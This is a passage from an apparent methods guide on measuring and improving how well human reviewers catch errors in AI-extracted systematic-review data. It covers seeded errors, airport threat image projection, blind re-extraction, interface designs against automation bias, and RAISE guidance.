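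Dictation errors can also be easy to spot. A misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, and the person who dictated it knows what they meant to say. In one test that O'Kane and colleagues describe, the software changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to a minimum of ten minutes. The sentence was grammatical, but an orthodontist would see at once that it was absurd. Language models write fluently, however, and a false statement in an AI-drafted note can be plausible for the patient and consistent with the rest of the note.

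Pre-filled forms can contain both obvious and plausible-looking mistakes. Almost anyone would notice a mean pain score of 382 on a scale that ends at 100, but a wrong standard deviation of 2.9 looks as normal as the numbers around it. In Beck and colleagues' study, people checking emissions tables likewise caught wrong digits far more often than figures that matched the table but broke the rules.

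## Measuring checkers with deliberately planted errors

Biro and colleagues planted the errors in the drafts themselves, so they knew how many the physicians missed. A review team can test its own checkers the same way. An auditor who does none of the checking changes some correct entries in the pre-filled forms to wrong ones, without telling the checkers which, then counts how many they correct. These planted errors are called seeded errors.

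### What acceptance logs and edit counts leave out

A checker's acceptance rate doesn't show how many errors they caught. If a machine gets 950 of 1,000 entries right, a checker who corrects all 50 errors and changes nothing else accepts 95% of the entries, but so does one who misses all 50 and changes 50 correct entries to wrong ones. Agreement between the machine's answers and the final data has the same problem, because it counts the same unchanged entries.

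For the 2026 scoping review *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions*, Microsoft's Copilot extracted data from 76 publications and two researchers in turn verified the output. They made minor amendments for 43 publications (57%), mainly to make descriptions consistent across studies and to calculate figures that the original authors had not reported. The researchers were clearly reading the forms, but a count of edits doesn't show how many wrong entries remained.

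Time is just as hard to interpret, since ten minutes on a form could mean careful reading, a confusing paper or a phone call.

None of these records includes the number of errors there were to find, but an auditor who seeds errors knows how many they seeded. A checker can catch a well-made seeded error only by using the source. For example, they could not tell from the back pain form alone that a sample size of 60 should be 54.

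### Planting, scoring and removing the errors

An audit of a data extraction project could go as follows.

1. Two people extract data from about ten studies without seeing the machine's answers. The auditor compares the results with the machine's output and lists its mistakes.
2. The auditor sorts the mistakes into types and decides how many of each to plant. If a third of the machine's mistakes were missing entries, a third of the planted ones should be too.
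3. The auditor picks entries at random and confirms each one against the paper. Without this step, the auditor might replace one wrong number with another.
4. The auditor plants the errors in a copy of the forms and keeps the machine's original output.
5. The auditor records each study, field, true value and planted value in a key that the checkers cannot open. One other person has access in case the auditor leaves.
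6. After the checking, the auditor scores each planted error as corrected, changed to another wrong value, or missed. Only the first counts as a catch.
7. Before anyone analyses the data, the auditor puts the confirmed true value back in every field on the key.

The back pain trial could supply several kinds of error:

| Type of error | Confirmed entry | Planted version | What the checker must do to catch it |
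|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong set of patients | 54 | 60 | Find the number analysed at 12 weeks |
| Wrong time point | 38.2 | 41.6 | Check the column heading |
| Unconverted statistic | 21.3 | 2.9 | Read the footnote and do the calculation |
| False "not reported" | 2 falls | "Not reported" | Search the text |
| Missing row | Disability at 12 weeks | No row | Compare the paper with the protocol |

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested language models as peer reviewers by planting errors in whole manuscripts, including altered numbers, exaggerated claims and reversed directions of effect. For example, a speed-up of 2.25 times in the results became 2.5 times in the abstract, an error that a reviewer can find by comparing the two sections. In an extraction form, the closest equivalent to a reversed effect is a pair of correct results entered under the wrong treatment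 groups. The students in Zhu's trial rarely fixed this kind of error.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Suppose the auditor plants 60 errors among the 1,000 entries and the checkers correct 42. The catch rate is 42 ÷ 60, or 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a percentage, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the catch rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 57% to 80%. If the auditor had planted only 20 errors and the checkers had caught 14, the catch rate would also be 70%, but the interval would run from 48% to 85%.

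The checkers will also have corrected some natural errors, the ones that the machine made by itself. Suppose they corrected 35, which the auditor confirms against the papers. If they caught natural errors at the same rate as planted ones, then

natural errors in total = 35 ÷ 0.70 = 50

and about 15 remain. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 70%, between 9 and 26 remain. The real uncertainty is wider, because chance also affects which natural errors the checkers happened to catch, and because a checker who misreads one table may miss several errors in it.

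The 15 errors don't include correct entries that the checkers changed to wrong ones, so the auditor should also look up every change they made. If the checkers introduced five errors this way, about 20 of the 1,000 entries are wrong after checking.

This calculation comes from software testing. Harlan Mills described it in a 1972 IBM report, according to *Software Quality*. One member of a test team plants a known number of faults in a program, and the others find as many faults as they can. The result helps the team decide when to stop testing and how far to trust the program. In an example from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. The program therefore started with about 300 real faults, of which about 81 remain.

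### When planted errors are easier to find

In both examples, the estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. If the planted ones are easier, checkers look better than they are and the data look cleaner. In every row of this table, the checkers have caught 70% of the planted errors and corrected 35 natural ones:

| Actual catch rate for natural errors | Natural errors in total | Natural errors remaining |
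|---|---|---|
| 85% | 41 | 6 |
| 70% | 50 | 15 |
| 50% | 70 | 35 |
| 35% | 100 | 65 |

The auditor sees the same two numbers each time, 42 and 35, and would estimate 15 remaining errors in all four cases.

Software faults vary in how hard they are to find, and those that remain late in testing are the harder ones, according to slides on software testing from Colorado State University. The same probably applies to errors in data extraction. If the software has already rejected impossible values, such as a pain score of 382 on a 100-point scale, the machine's remaining errors are harder to spot than planted errors that include such values.

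Even realistic planted errors can give a misleading estimate if their types are in the wrong proportions. Suppose 40 of the 60 planted errors are in simple fields, where the checkers catch 36 (90%), and 20 are in standard deviations, where they catch six (30%). The overall catch rate is still 70%. If 26 of the 35 natural errors they corrected were in simple fields and nine were in standard deviations, the estimated totals are about 29 errors in simple fields (26 ÷ 0.9) and 30 in standard deviations (9 ÷ 0.3). About 24 errors then remain, 21 of them in standard deviations, instead of the 15 implied by the overall catch rate.

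Estimating the catch rate separately for each type of error is therefore safer, but it takes more planted errors, because six catches out of 20 give an interval from 15% to 52%.

Planted errors could also be harder to find than natural ones. Natural errors clustered in Kravchuk and colleagues' test, so noticing one could lead a checker to others nearby. An auditor who plants only one error in each paper removes that clue. Copying some of the machine's actual clusters, such as a whole row from the wrong time point, would be more realistic.

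### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have far more experience with planted targets than any research field, but the idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 passage by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If screeners report the threat, they immediately see a message that it was artificial, and they inspect the bag again without it. If they miss it, they see a message that they missed it. *Threat Image Projection*, a page by the American airport security agency TSA, describes the system as a way to keep officers attentive and to evaluate them. In the European Union, screeners who find too few planted threats must have extra training.

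Planted threats seem to measure a real skill. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted threats did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's planted-threat score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

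However, the planted threats were easier to find. Screeners detected a larger share of them than of the items in covert tests, where they detected 79%. A planted-threat score can therefore distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones but overstate how many real weapons they would find. If the same were true in extraction, a 70% catch rate for planted errors would be an upper estimate of the catch rate for natural ones.

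Some planted threats are easy to spot because they look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images containing planted threats. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

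Flaws in the images themselves seem to matter only slightly. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on the same images. Badly aligned threats were easier to find, but the researchers estimated that correcting the alignment would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. That leaves most of the gap between planted and real threats unexplained, though implausible hiding places may account for some of it.

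Scoring individual checkers reliably takes many planted items. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. In the early years of their data, about 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job.

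They found that a standard formula predicted how reliability grew with the number of items. If r is the current reliability and the number of items increases k times, the new reliability is

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Doubling the number of items from 100 to 200 raises the reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, and cutting the number to 60 lowers it to 0.58. Extraction may differ, but on these figures 60 planted errors per checker would be too few to rank team members fairly.

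Checkers are even harder to rank when the planted errors are easy to find. Over the four years, as screeners found more of the planted threats, the number of planted threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189, because almost everyone was scoring near the top. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) could not rate cabin baggage screeners reliably even with seven months of data, probably for the same reason (*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

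Hofer and Schwaninger also found that individual screeners raised alarms on between 0% and 19% of bags without a planted threat. A few of these alarms may have been for real prohibited items. A screener who raises the alarm more readily will find more planted threats without being any better at telling them from harmless objects. Extraction is less vulnerable to this problem because a checker has to supply the right value as well as reject the wrong one, but the auditor should still report the false correction rate beside the catch rate.

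### Whether planting makes people more alert

Airports plant threats partly to counter the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging.

Experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest why planting errors might help. In one, 81 people searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in about 10% of the real displays. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays, 80% of which contained the same target. In the real displays, detection of that target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.

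Half the participants received no feedback on the extra displays, and the overall benefit was not reliably smaller for them. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets work mainly by making that kind of target seem more common. So an auditor can't expect to avoid the effect by keeping the results secret until the end.

Planted threats can also show when attention fades. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload detected planted threats less often after ten minutes. A review team could compare catch rates at the start and end of a long session, although it would need far more than 60 planted errors to see a small decline.

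Extra alertness helps checkers catch errors, but it can also distort an audit. In the example, planting 60 errors among 1,000 entries raises the error rate from 5% to 11%, and checkers might catch fewer of the errors in an ordinary week. If the auditor plants only wrong sample sizes, checkers may get better at catching only those. Knowing about the audit could also affect how carefully people work. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* suggests that reviewers might make fewer errors if they knew someone would double-check a sample of their data.

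A lower planting rate reduces the distortion. Airports typically plant test items in 1% to 4% of bags, and at 2% the auditor would need 3,000 entries to plant 60 errors. The auditor could also plant errors at different rates in different batches. If checkers catch 75% of planted errors when the rate is 6% and 60% when it is 1%, their ordinary catch rate is probably 60% or lower. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, researchers argue more broadly for this sort of variation. They want evaluations to test people and algorithms together when the algorithm performs well, moderately and poorly.

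Another way to test whether an audit changes how people check is to compare how many natural errors they correct with and without one. If the machine and the type of paper stay the same, but checkers correct 35 natural errors per 1,000 entries during an audit and 25 when they know there isn't one, the audit has probably made them more careful. A team might then decide to plant errors all the time, as airports do. Planted errors would then be part of the team's normal work, so the catch rate would describe that work.

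### Missing entries, leaks and deception

An audit that only alters values doesn't measure whether checkers notice missing entries. To measure that, the auditor has to delete correct information and see whether the checkers restore it. The deletions should resemble the machine's own omissions. If the form always has a row for disability, the auditor should empty the row or write "not reported", since removing it would look like a software fault. If the machine creates its own rows, the auditor can remove one completely. The auditor should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of error, and the estimate of 15 remaining errors covers only the kinds that were planted.

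The most serious danger is that a planted error ends up in the published review. In the example, the checkers missed 18 of the 60 planted errors, and a team that forgot to remove those 18 would more than double the number of wrong entries left in its data. Software testers face a similar risk when they insert faults into software, and Simon Fraser University refers readers to a caution about this practice in SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering.

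To restore the data, the auditor should overwrite all 60 fields with the confirmed values, not just the 18 where the checkers missed the error, and recalculate anything that depends on them, such as a standard deviation based on a planted standard error. A second person should then compare the final data with the key. The auditor must also check whether a planted error led the checkers to change a neighbouring field, write to the investigators or question whether the study belonged in the review. In screening, if the auditor plants "exclude" labels on relevant abstracts, every one of those abstracts must go back into the review before full-text screening.

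Airports largely avoid this risk because the artificial threat disappears as soon as the screener responds. Extraction software could do the same by revealing and removing planted errors when the checker submits each form. Planted values would then never reach the finished data, and checkers would get prompt feedback. But they would also learn what planted errors look like, so the auditor would have to keep varying them.

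Immediate feedback has another drawback. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who is told that a bag contained no planted threat may wrongly assume that it contains no threat at all. A checker who rejects a value and learns that the auditor hadn't planted an error there might likewise decide that the machine was right.

Staff may reasonably object to a colleague planting errors in their work. The airport system doesn't depend on keeping the method secret, and the screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew it was monitoring them. A review team can tell checkers in advance that it plants errors, roughly how often, who sees the results and what happens to the data afterwards, while keeping the locations secret. It should report results for the whole team unless it has enough planted errors to judge individuals. Given the reliability figures above, 60 errors are too few to justify disciplining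 someone, and doing so would also be bad for morale.

### Blind re-extraction of a random sample

A team that doesn't want to plant errors can have someone extract a random sample again without seeing the existing answers. This relies on errors that occurred naturally, so nothing false is added to the data, and it can reveal missing entries as well as wrong ones.

Hospitals have used this method to check data copied from patient records. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates*, describe a study of newborns at 30 American sites. A second person at each site re-extracted the first three cases, then one random case out of every 25. Software listed the differences, and the team went back to the records to settle them.

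Across 215 cases, the two people's entries differed in 2,394 places, but the first person was wrong in 573 of them (24%). Counting every disagreement as an error would have overstated the error rate about fourfold. The 573 errors came to 1.2% of all fields, or 3.0% of the fields that contained data.

The error rate fell by about half a percentage point with each further round. Garza and colleagues suggest that people learned from the discussions and from knowing that another check was coming. But only sites with many patients reached the later rounds, so some of the decline could reflect differences between sites.

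*Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) puts the average error rate in earlier research at 6.6%. The newborn study's rate was lower, at 1.0% to 2.6% in this analysis, but that study also used staff training and detailed instructions, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the audits alone. Garza and colleagues also cite a review of research using patient records in which only three articles, about 8%, reported measuring and controlling the error rate.

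Blind checks can also catch errors in machine output. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark for language models, one of the researchers labelled 420 items without seeing the automated scores, to prevent anchoring, and then reconciled the differences. The labels and scores differed on 42 items, 40 of them because software had misread a model's response.

Re-extraction gives a catch rate only if the team has also saved the machine's original answers. That rate doesn't assume that planted errors are as easy to find as natural ones, but measuring it takes much more work. If the machine is wrong in 5% of entries, finding 60 natural errors requires re-extracting about 1,200 entries, or 17 studies with 70 fields each. At 2%, it requires 3,000 entries, or 43 studies.

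| | Seeded errors | Blind re-extraction |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures directly | Catch rate for planted errors | Errors left after checking |
| Entries the auditor must look up to get 60 errors, if the machine is 95% accurate | 60, plus any changes that checkers made | About 1,200 |
| Main weakness | Planted errors may be easier or harder than natural ones | Both people may make the same mistake |
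| Risk to the published data | A planted error may remain | None from the audit itself |

A team could test checkers on both natural and planted errors. The ten studies that people extract at the start of a seeded audit reveal the machine's natural errors. If other checkers work on the machine's version of those studies without seeing the results, the auditor can compare their catch rates for natural and planted errors. At a 5% error rate, ten studies with 70 fields each would contain about 35 natural errors, enough to detect a large difference in difficulty between the two kinds but not a small one.

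Reviewers already use re-extraction to control quality. For *Epidemiology and Reporting Characteristics of Systematic Reviews of Biomedical Research*, researchers extracted 88 items from each of 300 reviews, then had two people independently extract data from a random 30 of those reviews. They found at least one disagreement on 42 of the 88 items, so one researcher verified those items in all 300 reviews. The sample identified which items to verify, but it didn't measure how well the verification worked.

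No published audit in evidence synthesis appears to have used seeded errors to measure checkers. In *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) searched the methods literature up to December 2016 and found only six studies of extraction errors, which covered how often errors occur, which extraction method people use and who does the extracting. An unpublished or differently named audit could exist, and software companies may have run their own. A review team that planted 60 errors and reported the result would provide a figure the field currently lacks.

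## Interfaces and workflows meant to keep checking real

A low catch rate shows a review team that its checkers are missing errors, but not how to help them. Designers have proposed changes to nearly every part of the form. Some changes hide the machine's answer for a while. Others make the source easier to open or show the checker more about how the machine reached its answer. Researchers have tested few of these changes in data extraction, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks, including meal planning, X-rays of dogs and mock criminal cases.

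### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

If checkers write down their own answer before seeing the machine's suggestion, the suggestion cannot influence that answer. In the back pain trial, the checker would find the results table, enter a standard deviation and then see the machine's 2.9. If they had entered 21.3, the mismatch would prompt them to look again, as it does when two people extract independently.

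Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven of them saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. The researchers scored accuracy separately for the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least:

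| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Own answer first | 94% | 66% |

The radiologists who answered first followed the AI a little less, whether it was right or wrong. With so few people, both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, answering first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Answering first would lower accuracy by 1.7 percentage points with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

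Answering first helped little because the radiologists then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, even though the AI alone was more accurate than they were. They also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but times varied so much between people that the study could have missed a real difference.

People in another experiment had the opposite problem and gave up correct answers. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three invented criminal cases from witness testimony. A supposed AI system gave the wrong verdict on the last case. Of the 74 people who judged that case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66.2% were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the verdict first.

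The advantage mostly disappeared once the first group also saw the AI's wrong verdict. Only 43.2% of them then answered correctly, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who saw the AI's verdict before giving their own. Of the 74 people in the first group, only ten ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong.

A review team can settle a mismatch better than either group could, because it has the paper. The software could keep the checker's first answer, show it beside the machine's, and require the checker to reopen the source whenever the two differ, with neither answer accepted by default. This rule is untested in data extraction, and it limits how much time the machine can save. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray anyway, but a checker who must find every number unaided has done a full extraction, so the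 machine saves only a second extractor's time.

### Waiting, asking and other cognitive forcing

Answering first is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think when deciding. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), medicine and aviation used such steps, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, long before they had AI.

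*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three versions in an experiment with 199 online workers. The workers saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

Some workers saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. In the forcing versions, workers had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These were the results for finding the ingredient to replace:

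| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | No advice to follow | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost to wrong suggestions, but people would still have done much better on those questions without any AI. The three forcing versions did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

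Forcing made no clear difference to overall accuracy. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it may have hurt when the AI was right. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people answered about 67% of questions correctly with forcing and 72% without it. The five-point loss could be due to chance. If the loss is real, and the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four points. That is a reason to reserve forcing for fields where the machine often fails or an error would be unusually harmful.

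Workers rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Buçinca and colleagues also found that people tended to give worse ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice, so a software company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction could easily choose the one whose users catch the fewest errors. Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, it raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

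A delay that is tolerable for 12 meals would add a lot of time to a review. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 70 fields takes 35 minutes, which would use up most of the 41 minutes per study that teams saved in Gartlehner and colleagues' live reviews. Limiting the delay to six important fields would reduce the wait to three minutes. Even then, the delay doesn't ensure that people check the data, because they can read email while they wait.

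Smaller obstacles may be more practical. Most commercial AI writing tools let people accept suggestions in batches, according to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), and an extraction form could omit that option. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type a replacement for each one they rejected. A form could make accepting take as much effort as correcting by having checkers type the value from the paper in either case. The software would have to hide the suggestion while they typed so that they couldn't copy it.

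### Links to the source

A source link lets the checker click on an entry and open the trial report at the passage from which the machine took it. This could make people check more, because someone who would not read ten pages to confirm a sample size may be willing to look at one highlighted line. However, easier access to the source did not reduce errors in the trial of the Data Abstraction Assistant.

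Links from extracted values to the source text may not reduce errors, because they also steer where the checker looks. Suppose the machine enters the six-month mean, 41.6, in the 12-week field. The link opens the right table and highlights 41.6 in the row for the exercise group. The number matches, but the "six months" heading is off the top of the screen. Someone searching for the 12-week result unaided would have started from that heading.

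An accurate quotation shows that the paper contains the number, but not that the number belongs in that field of the extraction form. A link that opens the whole table, with its title, column headings and footnotes, shows most of the context. For a calculated value, such as a standard deviation of 21.3, the link should also show the standard error, the group size and the calculation.

Research on labelling medical text suggests that people do not always question the passage a machine has chosen. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts reviewed suggestions from software that highlighted and labelled phrases in clinical text. When the phrase was right but the label was wrong, the median expert accepted the suggestion unchanged 17% of the time, with individuals ranging from 8% to 58%. In a version that also highlighted wrong phrases, people kept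 an average of 33% of the wrong phrases, and seeing them did not make people noticeably warier of wrong labels.

Software could instead show the checker several possible answers. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a design called evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each possibility without necessarily recommending one. For the sample size, the form might list 60 randomised (from the abstract) and 54 analysed (from the results table). The checker still wouldn't have to search for the numbers, but would have to decide which one the protocol requires. However, if the machine had missed the 54, its list would mislead the checker in much the same way as a single wrong answer.

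No link can support an entry of "not reported", because there is no passage to open. The software could list the pages and supplementary files that the machine read, which would at least reveal a file it had missed.

### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score is meant to show the checker which entries need the most attention. If the machine gives the sample size a score of 99% and the standard deviation a score of 60%, the checker can skim the first and recalculate the second. This works only if wrong entries tend to get low scores. A machine that has found "38.2 (2.9)" in the right table may give 2.9 a high score because the number looks plausible and only the footnote shows that it isn't a standard deviation.

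People also react to how software displays confidence. In the veterinary study, the software showed radiologists the AI's confidence in each finding and added a red triangle when that confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20% of findings with a confidence of 55 to 59%, but 48% of those with a confidence of 60 to 65%. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%. The AI was only slightly more confident in the second set of findings, so much of the jump probably came from the triangle. An extraction form that puts a green tick beside every entry above a threshold could have a similar effect, and checkers might ignore entries that are barely above it.

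Buçinca and colleagues tested a simpler display that added the simulated AI's confidence, as a percentage, to the explanation when that confidence was low. Workers who saw the percentage did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

Explanations meant to help a checker spot bad reasoning can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people work on three sets of problems with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not increase this gain, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

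In extraction, the explanation shown for a machine-filled 2.9 could be that the brackets in the table hold standard deviations. That sounds plausible, and the checker has to find the footnote to learn that it is false. Explanations are more useful when a person can test them quickly. If the form displays "2.9 × √54 = 21.3", a checker can confirm both inputs and repeat the calculation faster than they could work out the answer from scratch.

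### Blank fields and second models

A team can also turn off machine suggestions for the fields that matter most. If the standard deviation field is left blank, for example, the checker has no suggestion to accept and has to extract the value. If two people do this separately, the team also meets Cochrane's rule for outcome data, but it loses the time savings on those fields and the help of correct suggestions.

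Fields left blank for a person to complete have to be free of machine-filled clues to the answer. If the machine has filled in the time point and page number beside an empty mean, it has already chosen the table. Some products, including Covidence, fill in the form by default, so a team that wants blank fields has to switch suggestions off before anyone opens the study.

A second model can reveal errors much as a second person can. The software sends the paper to both models and flags the entries on which they differ. Errors are concentrated in these entries, which make up a small part of the form, so the checker finds them often enough to stay alert. However, people may stop checking the unflagged entries.

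Suppose the first model gets 50 of 1,000 entries wrong, and a checker without flags would catch 25 of those errors. With flags, the checker catches 80% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the unflagged ones.

| Errors flagged | Flagged errors caught | Other errors caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 28 | 1 or 2 | About 30 |
| 15 of 50 | 12 | 3 or 4 | About 16 |

The flags help less when the two models often make the same mistake. In Eicher and da Silva's screening study, a pair of models wrongly excluded the same four of 38 relevant papers. Two models reading the same confusing table might both miss the footnote. A team can reduce the danger by showing the flags only after the checker has finished the whole form, so that the flags add a second check without replacing the first.

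### Training and mandatory checkpoints

The other approach is to leave the interface unchanged and try to make people more careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They were making diagnoses, so the results apply to data extraction only by analogy.

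Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors, while for the other half the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received advice that was wrong in half the cases scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the second group.

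These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with wrong advice scored about 62% on the other three, a drop of about 23 points. Some of that drop comes from lacking useful help, because the other group had correct advice on the same cases and nobody worked without AI. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have made physicians more careful without protecting them completely.

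Review software can go further and require a person to approve the machine's work before the review continues. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, which uses language models to plan a review, analyse papers and write a report. A researcher has to approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report. The 63 people who tried it, mostly software engineering students and researchers, spent about 15 minutes on a simplified review and then filled in a questionnaire.

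Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted the system's summaries and reports without additional human checking. 22 people (34.9%) answered 4 or 5, which Islam and colleagues interpret as a willingness to accept the output unchecked. Another 22 were neutral, and 19 answered 1 or 2. People who expected the system to save more time tended to trust it more.

These answers are stated attitudes, and nobody observed whether the 22 would have skipped the check. Someone can trust a summary and still read the papers before publishing, and people might be more careful with their own review than with a 15-minute exercise. The study does show that some users see little need for the checking the system depends on, even though its designers made the checkpoints mandatory.

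The checkpoints were also weak because a user could pass each one with a single click. For the stages where errors do the most harm, Islam and colleagues suggest stronger checkpoints, such as requiring the user to open a cited source or confirm particular claims against the evidence. An extraction form could similarly block an entry until the checker has opened the relevant table, although the checker might still not read the table's footnote.

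### What current guidance requires

The main guidance on AI in reviews is RAISE, short for Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis. Its three papers, by more than 30 authors, give recommendations for reviewers, software developers and the organisations that publish reviews. Four of those organisations (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) support its aims in a joint position statement (Flemyng, 2025).

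Under the position statement, review authors remain responsible for everything in the review and should use AI only with human oversight. They must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgment, including one about which data to extract. They should name the tool, its version and the date of use, justify using it, and describe its limitations. Where possible and practical, they should also describe any steps they took to verify its output.

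*Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, distinguishes verification, which is checking the tool's output, from validation, which is testing the tool itself. In a back pain review, reviewers would verify the output by comparing the machine's entries with the trial reports, and validate the tool by finding out, perhaps on a sample of the trials, whether it works well enough for that review.

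The guidance is less clear about whether a team needs validation (testing the tool) or verification (having a person check its output). In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng says a team using a tool based on a language model has to do one or the other. Thomas and Hair list data extraction and screening under validation, and give drafting text and translating search queries as examples for verification. On their reading, checking every entry is not enough unless the team has also tested the tool.

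Neither the position statement nor these two accounts of RAISE specify how authors should show that the checking worked. Cochrane's reporting template has a space for the degree of human oversight, such as steps to review, verify or override the machine's answers. Authors could fill it truthfully by writing that one person reviewed every entry, however few errors that person caught. Flemyng also writes that authors who meet the expectations on responsibility, rigour and reporting therefore meet the one on human oversight. Oversight in this sense is mainly a justified decision to use the tool, which is a reasonable principle but does not measure anyone's attention.

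There is no agreement yet on how accurate a tool has to be. Cochrane has set limits for CESAR, its study of AI tools in about 15 review updates. It will stop using an extraction tool if sensitivity falls below 92% or major errors exceed 3%, and it has stricter targets that account for statistical uncertainty. None of these limits applies to the share of a tool's errors that human checkers catch. In Gartlehner and colleagues' live reviews, sensitivity was 89.4% with AI and 86.5% without it, so both methods would fail the 92% limit if CESAR measures sensitivity in the same way.

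### A workflow for a review of 40 trials

Suppose a team has finished screening, with people voting before they saw the machine's labels, and has 40 trials of exercise for back pain. Its data extraction form has 30 fields. The meta-analysis uses six, which are the sample size, mean and standard deviation for each of two groups at 12 weeks. The other 24 describe the trial, including its setting and funding. The team could proceed as follows, although no study has tested the whole sequence.

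| What the team does | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Gives the form a fixed row for every outcome and time point in the protocol | **Indirect evidence.** Naming the outcomes helped language models find more results. Nobody tested the effect on checkers. |
| 2. Has two people extract five trials without the machine, then compares its answers with theirs | **Guidance.** This is a small validation within the review. |
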